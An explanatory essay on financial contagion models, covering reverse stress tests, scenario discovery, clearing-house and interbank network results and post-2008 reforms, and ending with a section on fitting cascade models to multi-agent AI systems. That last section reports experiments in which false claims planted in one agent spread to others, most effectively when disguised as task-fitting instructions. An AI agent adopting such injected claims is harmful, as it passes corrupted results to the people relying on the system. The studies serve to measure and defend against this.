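A reverse stress test starts with an unacceptable loss, rather than a scenario, and searches for the smallest or most plausible shock that would cause it. The supervisor doesn't have to guess which scenario matters, and the search may find one that nobody had considered.

Regulators in the UK and the European Union require individual banks to run reverse stress tests. The European Central Bank's 2026 exercise covers 110 banks. FIS, a financial software company, says in *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks* that each bank must find a geopolitical scenario that would lower its core capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. Since each bank looks for its own scenario, the answers may not show which event would damage many banks at once. Grigat and Caccioli (2017), in *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*,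 run the search on a whole network instead.

### The smallest shock to 44 banks

Grigat and Caccioli use 2015 data on 44 large listed European banks. They know each bank's equity and its total lending to and borrowing from other banks, and they estimate the individual loans by maximum entropy. Losses spread by a version of linear DebtRank:

hᵢ(t) = uᵢ(t) + q Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ hⱼ(t−1)

The symbols h and Λ mean the same as in the earlier DebtRank formula. The new term uᵢ(t) is the share of its equity that bank i has lost directly on its outside assets by round t, and q is the share of a claim that lenders write off once the debtor has lost all its equity. The search then works as follows:

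1. Set the target. In most of the results, every bank must lose at least 10 per cent of its equity by round 20.
2. Consider all the ways in which direct losses could reach the target, at any bank and in any round.
3. Measure the size of each shock by squaring every new direct loss, as a share of the bank's equity, and adding up the squares.
4. Choose the shock with the smallest total.

Which shock is smallest depends on the measure in step 3. A loss of 10 per cent of equity at one bank counts twice as much as a loss of 5 per cent at each of two banks, and a 5 per cent loss counts the same at a small bank as at a large one. The smallest shock by this measure may not be the smallest in euros.

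The answer depends mainly on whether the growth factor, which is q times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, is above or below 1. Grigat and Caccioli solve the case of identical banks exactly. Their solution implies these direct losses, as a share of each bank's equity, for a final loss of 10 per cent:

| Growth factor | Direct loss needed, 10 rounds | Direct loss needed, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
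| 0.5 | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.73% |
| 1.38 | 0.25% | 0.010% |
| 1.5 | 0.14% | 0.0025% |

The largest eigenvalue of the estimated European network was 1.38, so the third row applies if q is 1 and the banks are treated as identical. For comparison, Grigat and Caccioli calculate that write-downs in 2008 cost Royal Bank of Scotland about 26 per cent of its equity and UBS about 42 per cent. Banks routinely lose 0.01 per cent of their equity without starting a cascade, so this result reflects the linear rule more than the condition of the banks. Going from 10 to 20 rounds cuts the required shock by a factor of about 25 in the third row but hardly changes it in the first.

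Grigat and Caccioli acknowledge that linear DebtRank tends to overstate losses, so they suggest treating the results as lower bounds, meaning that a real shock would have to be at least this large to cause the damage. That is reasonable relative to models in which only defaults spread losses, provided that q is 1. It is less safe in general, because the model leaves out fire sales and withdrawals of funding, and either could allow a smaller shock to cause the same damage.

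As the growth factor rises towards 1, the required shock is also concentrated on fewer banks. Grigat and Caccioli attribute this to differences in how much banks have lent relative to their equity, since identical banks would all receive the same shock. With a growth factor of 1.5, applying only the five largest shocks produced roughly 70 per cent of the total loss, while shocking five banks chosen at random did not. However, a growth factor of 1.5 requires a q of about 1.09, meaning a lender would lose more than its whole claim when a debtor failed. Grigat and Caccioli present this case as a hypothetical system with more leverage, so the 70 per cent is not an estimate for Europe in 2015.

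They then compare two ways of adding 5 per cent to the banks' total equity. The targeted policy divides the new capital in proportion to each bank's share of the smallest shock, while the uniform policy raises every bank's equity by 5 per cent. When the growth factor is below 1, the two policies reduce losses by similar amounts, the uniform one by slightly more. Above 1, the targeted policy works much better. Each further percentage point of capital reduces losses by less than the one before.

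The test favours the targeted policy, because it measures losses in the same scenario that determined which banks received the capital. A fairer test would use other shocks too. The ranking behind the policy is better supported. In the preprint, Grigat and Caccioli changed the banks' equity at random by up to 10 per cent in each of 100 trials, and banks moved by 0.8 places on average and never by more than six. The published version reports similar rankings with data from 2014 and 2016. These checks all use linear DebtRank, so they do not show whether another spreading rule would identify the same banks.

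### Measuring plausibility

The smallest shock is not necessarily the most likely one. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, judge plausibility by the distribution of risk factors such as interest rates and house prices. The usual measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is how many standard deviations a scenario lies from typical conditions, allowing for correlations. For two factors:

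distance² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here x and y are the movements of the two factors in standard deviations, and ρ is their correlation. Suppose interest rates and mortgage arrears have a correlation of 0.6. If both rise by 2 standard deviations, the distance is 2.2. If rates rise by 2 and arrears fall by 2, it is 4.5, because the movements are the same size but the combination is more unusual.

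Breuer and colleagues set a maximum distance and search for the worst loss within it. A reverse stress test can use the same distance measure to search for the nearest scenario that causes a given loss.

Fixing the distance also avoids a problem that arises from instead searching the region that contains, say, 95 per cent of the probability. With normally distributed factors, that region extends to a distance of 2.4 for two factors and 4.3 for ten, so adding eight irrelevant factors would make the same portfolio look about 75 per cent riskier.

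Scenarios can be ranked by distance without knowing the probability of a crisis, but deciding how much to spend on preventing one usually requires that probability, which is hard to estimate because crises are rare. For example, a normal distribution and a heavy-tailed Student distribution with four degrees of freedom can have the same standard deviations and correlations. Both give about an 8 per cent chance of a scenario at a distance of at least 2.2. For a distance of at least 4.5, the normal distribution gives a chance of about 1 in 22,000 and the Student distribution 1 in 121. Data from ordinary years provide little evidence about which distribution is right.

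This problem directly affects methods that select scenarios by probability. Cohort, Corbetta and Laachir (2020) describe fitting a Student distribution to past data to estimate how likely a scenario is. Mokinski (2017), in a paper for the German central bank, has the user choose the probability that a more severe scenario occurs, then selects the most plausible scenario of the corresponding severity. A user who asks for a 1-in-100 scenario has to trust the model's estimate of what happens once in a hundred years.

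### Finding the conditions under which a policy fails

In scenario discovery, analysts put off estimating probabilities for as long as possible. The method is part of robust decision-making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for what Lempert (2020) calls deep uncertainty, where the people making a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely different futures are or what their actions will lead to. Lempert argues that scenarios chosen by experts can be biased or irrelevant to the decision, and that analysts should derive scenarios from model results instead. They run a model of a proposed policy under many combinations of settings, then look for a simple description of the combinations in which the policy fails.

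For example, suppose banks hold €1,000 billion of the same bonds, and a rule requires them to keep €40 billion in cash. If lenders withdraw more than that, the banks sell bonds to cover the difference, which lowers the price. The rule fails if the banks lose more than €30 billion. The table gives the loss in billions of euros for 25 combinations of the two uncertain quantities:

| Price fall per €10 billion sold | Withdrawals of €40bn | €80bn | €120bn | €160bn | €200bn |
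|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 0.2% | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.3% | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 48 |
| 0.4% | 0 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

The rule fails in nine combinations. Eight of them have withdrawals of at least €120 billion and a price fall of at least 0.3 per cent, and the rule succeeds in only one combination that meets both conditions. Raising the withdrawal threshold to €160 billion leaves only failures but misses three of the nine. When a model has dozens of uncertain settings, analysts use an algorithm to find such conditions, and they must still trade off capturing every failure against excluding successes.

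A supervisor can then compare policies. If the rule required €80 billion in cash, it would fail in only five combinations, all with withdrawals of at least €160 billion and a price fall of at least 0.3 per cent.

The share of combinations that fail depends on which values the analyst included, so it is not a probability. But the supervisor may now need only a rough probability. Suppose the extra cash costs €0.2 billion a year and preventing a failure saves €20 billion. The stricter rule is then worthwhile if the four combinations in which it prevents a failure have a total probability of more than 1 per cent a year. Judging whether a probability is above 1 per cent is easier than estimating it, although even a century of data on crises may be too little to tell.

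The table still depends on the spreading rule. If the banks sold bonds to restore their leverage after a loss, as they do in some fire-sale models, they would sell more and the rule would fail more often. Analysts can include several selling rules among the settings, but they cannot include a channel they have not thought of, and most modellers had not thought of money market funds before 2008.

### Asking firms what they would do

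The Bank of England tried to reduce its reliance on assumed reactions by asking firms how they would respond to a crisis. Its system-wide exploratory scenario involved about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. It started with a scenario, so it was not a reverse stress test. The scenario was a ten-day market shock after a sudden rise in geopolitical tension, in which yields on UK government bonds (gilts) rise by 1.15 percentage points, the extra yield on sterling corporate bonds rises by 1.3 points, and a mid-sized hedge fund defaults (Bank of England, 2024).

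In the first round, which began in November 2023, the Bank asked the non-bank firms to work out their losses day by day and explain what they would do. Banks reported how much they would lend and which assets they would buy from clients. The Bank compared the answers, scaled them up to whole markets and looked for conflicts between firms' expectations. In the second round, it made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' combined actions and asked how their responses would change.

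The firms' actions amplified the shock most in the corporate bond market. Non-bank firms faced about £94 billion of margin calls, which they met mainly by handing over securities. Many pension schemes invest through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which use borrowing to hold more gilts. After meeting their margin calls, these funds asked the schemes for £16.5 billion to rebuild their safety buffers. The schemes raised much of the money by selling corporate bonds or withdrawing from funds that then had to sell, while insurers and banks were selling too.

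Banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion of these bonds, and five banks accounted for 85 per cent of that. About £3 billion of sell orders had no buyer. When the Bank specified lower prices in the second round, about £2 billion of sell orders still had no buyer. The Bank concluded that prices would have to fall further, but it found no sign that the lower prices would set off large new rounds of selling. The published figures are mostly amounts of cash and securities, so they do not give an amplification factor.

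The gilt market held up. Non-bank firms sold about £4.7 billion of gilts, compared with the £38 billion that LDI and pension funds sold during the 2022 gilt crisis. The Bank also worked backwards to see how close the market was to trouble. After another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilt sales, banks would have been unwilling to buy more without a wider gap between buying and selling prices.

Asking firms directly also revealed mistaken expectations, which a model with fixed reaction rules could easily miss. More than half of the fund managers counted on borrowing more through repos to meet urgent needs, but over a third of these had at least one fund to which no participating bank would lend more. Banks and brokers that deal directly with clearing houses also overestimated initial margin, the deposit that covers possible future losses. Their median estimate was nine times the clearing houses'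 own.

What firms say they would do is only a prediction. The Bank notes that decision-makers at banks may be more cautious about buying bonds in a real crisis. The sample also favours large firms, which banks said they would prioritise when lending was scarce. The Bank considers the results most useful for understanding how firms react and affect one another, and does not present them as a forecast.

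The amounts can also go out of date quickly. Hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market in October 2023, the date of the balance sheets in the exercise. A year later, they were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimates that a similar shock, combined with a 10 per cent cut in repo lending to hedge funds, could then have caused up to £5 billion of additional gilt sales. That would have more than doubled the sales in the exercise and used up the banks' remaining capacity to buy.

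The Bank of England has committed to updating the findings periodically. Its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* included a second system-wide exercise. The second exercise covers private markets, where companies raise money from investment funds instead of issuing publicly traded shares and bonds.

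## Financial reforms that rest on simple network results

After 2008, governments rewrote the rules on derivatives, loans between large banks and how banks organise themselves. No contagion model could reliably forecast how much loss the rules would prevent, but a regulator may not need a forecast to know that a rule reduces contagion. Three simple results about networks are relevant to whether that is true.

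### Links that dilute losses and links that spread them

Gai and Kapadia's *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2008) models 1,000 identical banks linked at random. For every 100 of assets, each bank has 4 of equity and 20 in loans to other banks, divided evenly among its borrowers. When one bank fails, its lenders recover nothing. A lender with five borrowers or fewer loses at least 4 and fails, while a lender with six or more survives.

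Extra links therefore have two effects. They give a failed bank more lenders to harm, but they also shrink each lender's loss. The reproduction number combines the two:

R = average number of lenders per bank × chance that a failed bank's lender has five borrowers or fewer

| Average number of lenders | Chance that a lender is vulnerable | R |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 63% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 29% | 1.7 |
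| 8 | 10% | 0.8 |

Cascades can grow when R is above 1, which in this example happens when banks have an average of about 1 to 7.5 lenders. In the simulations, the chance that more than 5 per cent of banks failed peaked at around 80 per cent, when banks had three or four lenders each. With more than eight lenders, contagion broke out at most five times in 1,000 trials, but each time every bank failed. The formula doesn't predict these collapses because it leaves out lenders that have lent to two failed banks.

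Gai and Kapadia call such a system "robust-yet-fragile". They cite an average of 15 links per bank in real systems, which would make contagion rare but very widespread. Equity matters a lot near the edge of the contagion window. If banks with eight lenders each had 3 units of equity instead of 4, R would rise from 0.8 to 1.5.

Andrew Haldane, then in charge of financial stability at the Bank of England, and the ecologist Robert May drew on a different model in the journal *Nature* in 2011. May had shown in 1972 that a large, randomly connected ecosystem is almost certain to be unstable unless

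typical strength of an interaction × √(number of species × share of possible links present) < 1

The condition assumes that each species, left alone, returns to its normal numbers at a rate of 1. With 100 species and a tenth of the possible links, interactions must be weaker than about 0.32 for the system to be stable, and adding links lowers that limit. Haldane and May argued that regulators should look at the whole system, keep banks from all becoming alike, and divide the system into modules so that trouble in one part stays there.

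Whether more links destabilise banks in the same way depends on the strength of each link. If a bank divides a fixed amount of lending among more borrowers, as Gai and Kapadia assume, each link weakens in proportion and the left side of May's condition falls, so extra links make the system more stable. If banks lend more in total as they add borrowers, the left side can rise and extra links can destabilise the system. The physicist Neil Johnson warned in the same journal that making policy by analogy is risky.

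*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows that the effect of dense links also depends on the size of the shock. Its model uses the clearing calculation, but each bank pays its outside creditors first. The effect changes when the shock exceeds the banks' combined spare resources, which are what they have left after paying those creditors.

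Suppose four banks each have 5 to spare, 20 in all, and each owes other banks 30 and is owed 30 by them. One bank suffers the whole shock. The table shows how many banks default:

| Shock | Every bank owes every other | Banks owe one another in a ring | Two separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 24 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

After a shock of 16, the first bank falls 11 short on its debts. In the dense network, its three creditors lose about 3.7 each and survive. In the ring, its only creditor takes the whole loss of 11, fails, and passes on a loss of 6. A shock of 24 is more than the four banks together can absorb, so all four fail in any network that connects them. If the banks are instead split into two unconnected pairs, the pair that the shock doesn't hit survives.

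### When central clearing raises exposures

In 2009, the G20 governments agreed that dealers should clear all standardised derivatives through clearing houses by the end of 2012. A clearing house, also called a central counterparty, steps between the two sides of a trade so that each has a contract with it instead of with the other. This kind of clearing is separate from the clearing model. Pirrong, of the University of Houston, writes that the mandate was based partly on the beliefs that clearing allows more netting and that clearing houses will demand rigorous collateral. The mandate therefore rested on the expected direction of clearing's effects, and it contained no number other than the deadline.

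Central clearing can reduce or increase dealers' exposures. Suppose A owes B 10 on credit default swaps, B owes C 10 and C owes A 10. Their exposures total 30. If a clearing house takes over all three contracts, each dealer owes the clearing house as much as the clearing house owes the dealer, and the exposures vanish. Now suppose A owes B 10 on credit default swaps and B owes A 10 on interest rate swaps. The two debts cancel. If the dealers clear only the credit default swaps, B has a claim of 10 on the clearing house and A has a claim of 10 on B, so their exposures rise from zero to 20.

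Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, work out which effect is larger. In their simplest case, N dealers trade K equally risky classes of derivatives with one another, and the value of each position follows an independent bell curve. The calculation has four steps:

1. Gains and losses in different classes partly cancel, so the average exposure to one dealer grows with √K, not K.
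2. Without clearing, each dealer's total exposure is proportional to (N − 1)√K.
3. Clearing one class leaves (N − 1)√(K − 1) with the other dealers. It adds √(N − 1) with the clearing house, where positions against all N − 1 dealers net against each other.
4. Clearing therefore reduces the average exposure only if K is less than N² / (4(N − 1)).

| Dealers | Classes | Exposure without clearing | Exposure with one class cleared | Change |
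|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12.7 | 12.0 | −6% |
| 10 | 4 | 18.0 | 18.6 | +3% |
| 20 | 4 | 38.0 | 37.3 | −2% |
| 20 | 6 | 46.5 | 46.8 | +1% |

Duffie and Zhu show that with four classes of derivatives, clearing one class centrally reduces exposures only if there are at least 15 dealers. They also show that clearing different classes in separate clearing houses always produces higher exposures than clearing them together.

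The case for clearing looks much weaker when the classes of derivatives have realistic sizes. *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives* (Cont and Kokholm, 2012) applies the method to the market values of six classes in June 2010, when interest rate contracts made up 71 per cent of the total and credit default swaps 7 per cent. Removing the credit default swaps from a pair of dealers' netting reduces their exposure to each other by only about 0.4 per cent, so clearing would need 461 dealers to reduce the average exposure.

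Cont and Kokholm then change two assumptions. If credit default swaps are three times as risky per dollar as the other classes, the number of dealers needed falls to 54. If the classes also have a correlation of 0.1, it falls to 17, because netting across classes offers less protection when they move together. With a correlation of 0.2 and double the risk, 11 dealers are enough. From prices in 2007–09, they estimate that credit default swaps are about 2.5 times as risky. That would require roughly 76 dealers if the classes were uncorrelated, so the favourable answer depends on the correlation as well as on the risk.

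For a more realistic test, they used the reported contract volumes of the ten largest American dealers in early 2009 and added ten identical European ones. The table gives total expected exposure as a share of its level without any clearing:

| What dealers clear | Uncorrelated classes | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate swaps only | 74% | 73% |
| Credit default swaps only | 102% | 99% |
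| Both, in separate clearing houses | 64% | 62% |
| Both, in one clearing house | 56% | 55% |

Clearing interest rate swaps clearly helps, and clearing credit default swaps helps once interest rate swaps are already cleared. Clearing credit default swaps alone barely changes total exposure, and whether it raises or lowers the total depends on a small correlation. Cont and Kokholm did not know who traded with whom, so they assumed that each dealer split its positions among the others in proportion to their size. Their estimate therefore has the same weakness as the reconstructed interbank tables.

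The benefit is also smaller for extreme exposures. With two clearing houses and uncorrelated classes, JP Morgan Chase's expected exposure falls by 35 per cent, but the exposure it exceeds 1 per cent of the time falls by only 8 per cent. Kubitza, Getmansky Sherman and Pelizzon study extreme market movements directly and find that traders with one-sided bets face substantially more counterparty risk with central clearing than without it, while traders with balanced positions benefit. Clearing house members share the losses from a default, and traders with one-sided bets bear a larger share because they post more margin.

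According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?*, centrally clearing one asset class can raise both the average and the variance of exposures when a few dealers trade many classes. In intermediate cases, it raises the average but reduces the variance. A regulator must then decide which of the two matters more to judge whether clearing raises or lowers risk.

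### What the 2025 test of clearing houses covered

Clearing also concentrates risk in the clearing house. International standards require large clearing houses to hold enough money in advance to survive the default of the two members that would cost them most, a rule called Cover-2. The number two reflects a judgement about prudence and did not come from a contagion model.

A clearing house pays for a default in a fixed order. It first uses the failed member's initial margin and default fund contribution, then part of its own capital, then the surviving members' contributions to the fund. After that, it can ask the surviving members for more money.

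The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* (2025) applied this sequence to the three British clearing houses. In the scenario, which the Bank rates as a 1-in-3,500 event, American shares fall 13 per cent in two days and British ten-year bond yields rise 0.79 percentage points in five days. At each clearing service, the two members whose default would cause the largest losses both default, and none of their clients can move to another member.

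| Clearing service | Share of default fund used | Share used if large positions are costly to sell |
|---|---|---|
| ICE Clear Europe (energy and other futures) | 19% | 39% |
| LME Clear (metals) | 12% | 53% |
| LCH ForexClear (currencies) | 0% | 16% |
| LCH RepoClear (loans secured on gilts) | 0.4% | 0.4% |

No service exhausted its fund. The Bank also drew 50,000 scenarios from a distribution fitted to past market movements and used a simpler model to test about 1,000 of the most severe. Fewer than ten exhausted the funds at any clearing house. Because the Bank selected the scenarios for severity and removed similar ones, this count does not imply a probability of one in 100 or one in 5,000.

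The figures in the second column depend on how quickly a clearing house can sell, which the Bank assumed to be a quarter of a normal day's trading volume in each product per day. The Bank says the actual costs are much harder to observe than the losses in the first column, so the 53 per cent for metals is considerably less certain than the 12 per cent.

The test measures whether first-round losses stay within the clearing house. The Bank assumed the defaults rather than deriving them from the scenario. To allow for members that belong to several clearing houses, it made the same pair default at all three, but it did not calculate whether the surviving members would get into trouble after losing part of their contributions. It did examine one way stress could reach the wider system, through the payments clearing houses demand when prices change. These would total about £90 billion, most of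 it from banks, which would receive almost as much back. Non-bank firms would owe £17 to £40 billion before counting what they receive.

The test therefore supports the view that British clearing houses are unlikely to start a cascade after two defaults, but it cannot show whether the system is safer with them than without them. Supervisors separately check how clearing houses handle a default in practice. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings from the 2025 CCP global international default simulation* (2026) reports that in November 2025, 38 clearing houses around the world rehearsed the default of one shared hypothetical member.

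### Exposure limits and the interconnectedness score

The Basel Committee's large-exposures standard caps a bank's exposure to any one counterparty at 25 per cent of its core capital, or 15 per cent when both are among the world's most systemically important banks. The Committee says the standard is meant to let a bank survive a counterparty's sudden failure, and that the tighter cap is also meant to reduce contagion between the largest banks. The 25 per cent cap follows guidance from 1991. In 2013 the Committee proposed setting the tighter cap between 10 and 15 per cent, and it later chose 15.

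In 2016 the Federal Reserve published a calculation for its own 15 per cent limit. Defaults of giant banks tend to coincide, so a loan from one to another is riskier than an equal loan to an ordinary firm. The Fed's economists looked for the limit that would make the two risks comparable. Their model includes correlated defaults but not the spread of losses through a network.

The cap gives strong protection under default-based rules. At 15 per cent, a healthy bank that recovers nothing from failed counterparties loses all its capital only if at least seven large ones fail together, or four if it has already lost half its capital. In Gai and Kapadia's terms, no healthy bank is vulnerable to a single failure, so R falls to zero.

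Under linear DebtRank, the same cap guarantees much less. If 29 banks each had claims worth 15 per cent of their equity on each of the other 28, the largest eigenvalue would be 28 × 0.15 = 4.2, well above 1, the level at which small losses start to grow. Keeping it below 1 would require a cap of about 3.6 per cent. Real exposures are mostly well below the cap, so this is not an estimate of actual risk, but it shows that whether a 15 per cent cap is safe depends on how losses are assumed to spread.

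The capital surcharge for the largest banks is based on a score with five equally weighted parts: size, interconnectedness, cross-border activity, complexity, and how hard a bank would be to replace. The Basel Committee justified including interconnectedness on the grounds that one firm's distress can make others more likely to fail through the network of contracts between them. It considered using models to measure systemic importance but judged them too undeveloped and not robust enough.

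The Basel Committee measures a bank's interconnectedness by averaging its shares of three totals for a sample of large banks: claims on financial firms, debts to financial firms, and securities issued. If the shares are 6, 6 and 3 per cent, the average of 5 per cent counts as 500 points, and a fifth of that, 100 points, goes into the bank's total score. Surcharge bands are 100 points wide, and moving up one usually adds 0.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets to the bank's required capital.

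This score ignores who owes whom. That may reduce its accuracy only slightly, since totals alone did nearly as well as anything else at ranking banks by DebtRank in the multi-country comparison. Its bigger weakness is treating claims and debts alike, because in the clearing model a bank's debts to others determine how much harm its failure can do, while its claims determine how much harm it can suffer.

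The Federal Reserve explained the size of its capital surcharge with a calculation. It reasoned that if one bank's failure would do twice the damage of another's, the first should hold enough capital to make its failure half as likely. The Fed used past bank losses to estimate how capital affects the chance of failure, but it measured the damage by each bank's systemic importance score, so an error in the score leads to an error in the capital requirement.

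### Ring-fencing

Ring-fencing is the closest of these reforms to Haldane and May's modules. Since 2019, large British banks have had to put deposits from households and small businesses into a separate company that cannot trade securities or lend to most other financial firms. According to the Bank of England's *Ring-fencing*, the aim is to protect core retail services from risks elsewhere in the group. The Independent Commission on Banking, which proposed the reform in 2011, argued that a ring-fence would have given the government an alternative to putting £45 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland, whose losses arose mostly in its global markets business.

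The rule originally applied to banks with more than £25 billion of retail deposits, and the government raised this to £35 billion in 2025. Exempting smaller banks spares them the cost of restructuring, but the threshold measures a bank's size rather than how much harm it could pass on.

A later network analysis, *Ring-fencing in financial networks* (Bardoscia and Pang, 2023), uses a model in which banks mark down claims on weaker debtors. Suppose a group has assets of 100 and debts of 95, so its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 20. If it gives its ring-fenced bank assets of 50 and debts of 47, that bank's leverage is 16.7. The rest of the group has assets of 50 and debts of 48, so its leverage is 25, and other banks that have lent to it mark down their claims. If all groups divide themselves this way, the ring-fenced retail banks become safer, but the banking system's total equity can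 fall.

The result comes from splitting a fixed balance sheet, and it leaves out any gain to investors who hold claims on the safer part. Bardoscia and Pang acknowledge that banks can respond by shrinking the riskier part, and they cite evidence that affected groups substantially cut their investment banking before the rule took effect. Chavaz and Elliott (2020), in *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking*, find that ring-fencing pushed deposit money towards mortgages, which changed competition and risk-taking in markets the reform did not target.

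Market prices suggest that the overall effect of ring-fencing is favourable. Erten, Neamtu and Thanassoulis (2026), in *The ring-fencing bonus*, find that repo lenders charge ring-fenced groups less, and that the discount grows in times of stress. This shows that lenders consider these groups safer, but not whether they expect fewer failures or a more reliable rescue.

### Whether the direction is enough

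A regulator who knows only the direction of a rule's effect can still defend the rule if that direction holds for the shocks that matter. In the four-bank example, the direction depends on the size of the shock. Suppose an exposure limit leads two separate pairs of banks to spread the same lending across all four. Defaults fall from two to one after a shock of 16 but rise from two to four after a shock of 24. This is a serious objection because regulators worry most about large shocks.

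The objection that exposure limits make networks denser probably has little force in calm conditions. Dense links do harm in this model only if one bank's loss exceeds the combined spare resources of every bank connected to it, which is an enormous loss for a national banking system. In a crisis, the threshold falls. If each of the four banks has already lost 2, they have 12 to spare between them, and a shock of 16 is enough to bring down the dense network. Exposure limits also allow banks to lend less to one another in total, which would reduce the loss that can spread after a shock of any size.

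The case for equity requirements is stronger than the case for rules that rearrange links. If each of the four banks had 7 to spare instead of 5, a shock of 24 would again cause one default in the dense network, compared with two in the pairs. Extra equity also lowers R in Gai and Kapadia's model and the largest eigenvalue in DebtRank. However, a higher requirement reliably reduces contagion only if banks meet it by raising equity. A bank that meets it by selling assets in a falling market can cause the fire sale that the requirement was meant to prevent.

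## Fitting cascade models to AI agents and the precision to expect

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks, often using the output of other agents. Researchers can plant an error in one agent, record which others adopt it, and repeat the experiment as often as their budget allows. Regulators cannot repeatedly make a bank fail to see what happens to its lenders.

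In these experiments each agent is a node, and it usually counts as failed once it relies on a false claim from another agent. The transmission probability, τ, is the chance that a failure at one agent causes a failure at an agent that depends on it. Several teams estimated τ or something similar in 2026. Their estimates are more useful if they are precise and hold for systems the teams didn't measure.

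### An epidemic curve for five agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, gave a random codeword to one of five agents and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds of messages. They ran 20 trials for each of four communication patterns and fitted this equation to the average result (the paper uses other letters for τ and μ):

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − μ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [ 1 − Πⱼ (1 − τ sⱼ(t)) ]

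Here sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the codeword in round t, and μ is the chance that an agent drops it in any round. Πⱼ multiplies over the agents whose messages i reads, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one of them passes the codeword on. τ applies per round. If τ is 0.37 and an agent reads two others that have adopted the codeword, its chance of adopting it in that round is 1 − 0.63², or about 60 per cent.

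| Communication pattern | τ | μ | Share of agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (all messages pass through a central agent) | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some two-way links | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves typically miss the observed ones by only 3 to 7 percentage points. But each fit adjusts two parameters to match four points on an average curve, and Xie and colleagues did not hold back any trials to test it, so the experiment doesn't test whether the equation can predict new curves.

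Some parameters were also at the edge of their allowed range. The best-fitting value of μ for the star was exactly 0, and in a variant of the equation, τ reached its maximum of 1 in three of the four patterns. A value at the limit usually means that the data contain too little information to estimate it or that the equation has the wrong form. Here, nearly every agent had the codeword within five rounds, so there was little chance to see how quickly agents drop it.

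This affects Xie and colleagues' risk measure, which is τ times the network's largest eigenvalue, divided by μ. For the star, the measure is 134 if μ is 0.01 and 67 if μ is 0.02, and we cannot tell from the data which is right. Xie and colleagues recognise the problem and, when μ is near zero, only check whether τ times the eigenvalue exceeds μ.

That simpler check can also mislead. The largest eigenvalue of a one-way chain is 0, because messages never return to an agent that sent them, so the check predicts that errors won't grow. In the experiment, though, the codeword reached 92 per cent of the agents. The eigenvalue was misleading for the five-bank network for the same reason. The check can also wrongly predict growth. It did so when Xie and colleagues added software that screens messages to a group in which every agent reads every other, where the false claim reached only 8 per cent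 of the agents. They call their measure a heuristic and not a "calibrated risk predictor".

They also fitted the equation to logs of simulated attacks on six software frameworks for organising groups of agents. The typical error rose to about 17 percentage points. Two of the frameworks use a star pattern, but τ was 0.22 in one and 0.47 in the other. The false claim ended up in the final result of 42 per cent of tasks in the first and almost all tasks in the second, so measurements from one could not have predicted the outcome in the other.

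The wording of the error mattered even more. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim plainly, it rarely ended up in the final result, but when they presented it as an instruction that fitted the task, it did in at least 85 per cent of runs in five of the six frameworks. A value of τ therefore describes a particular kind of error in a particular system.

### Errors that shrink along a chain

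Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors became less common as agents passed answers along. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, on ten subjects including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split the 1,250 answers into individual claims and scored how poorly reference facts supported each one, from 0 (fully supported) to 1.

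In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last, a ratio of 0.64. The ratio in the two-agent chains was 0.84. These ratios compare the last agent with the first, so they are not amplification factors in the sense used for banks. Factual accuracy in the three-agent chains also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later agents deleted or distorted some correct claims.

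The two studies do not necessarily conflict. An agent has no reason to reject a meaningless codeword, but it may recognise a false statement about photosynthesis. Jamshidi and colleagues tracked false claims from one agent to the next in the chains. Agents corrected or weakened the claim in 55 per cent of the tracked cases and made it worse in 7 per cent.

However, the chains probably do not isolate the effect of passing an answer on, because the published averages suggest that the study's three language models always worked in the same order. The average score for GPT-5.3 equals the average for all first agents, and the average for LLaMA-3 equals the average for the last agent in the three-agent chains, to six decimal places. The scores may have fallen because the last model was better at this task, so a chain that starts with LLaMA-3 could behave quite differently. The ratios describe the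 recorded chains but do not predict the results of others.

### Predicting answers to new questions

The most demanding test among the 2026 studies is by Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. Their method, REPA, works as follows:

1. Run a group of agents twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error.
2. Have another language model score how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1, for four kinds of error.
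3. Estimate how changes in earlier agents' outputs affect each agent's input, and how changes in its input affect its output.
4. For a new question, measure only the change at the point where the error enters, then multiply the estimated effects along the workflow to predict the change in the final output.

For example, suppose one agent's output changes by 0.8 for each unit of change in its input, half of that change reaches a second agent's input, and the second agent's output changes by 0.6 for each unit of change in its own input. A change of 1 in the first agent's input then changes the second agent's output by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

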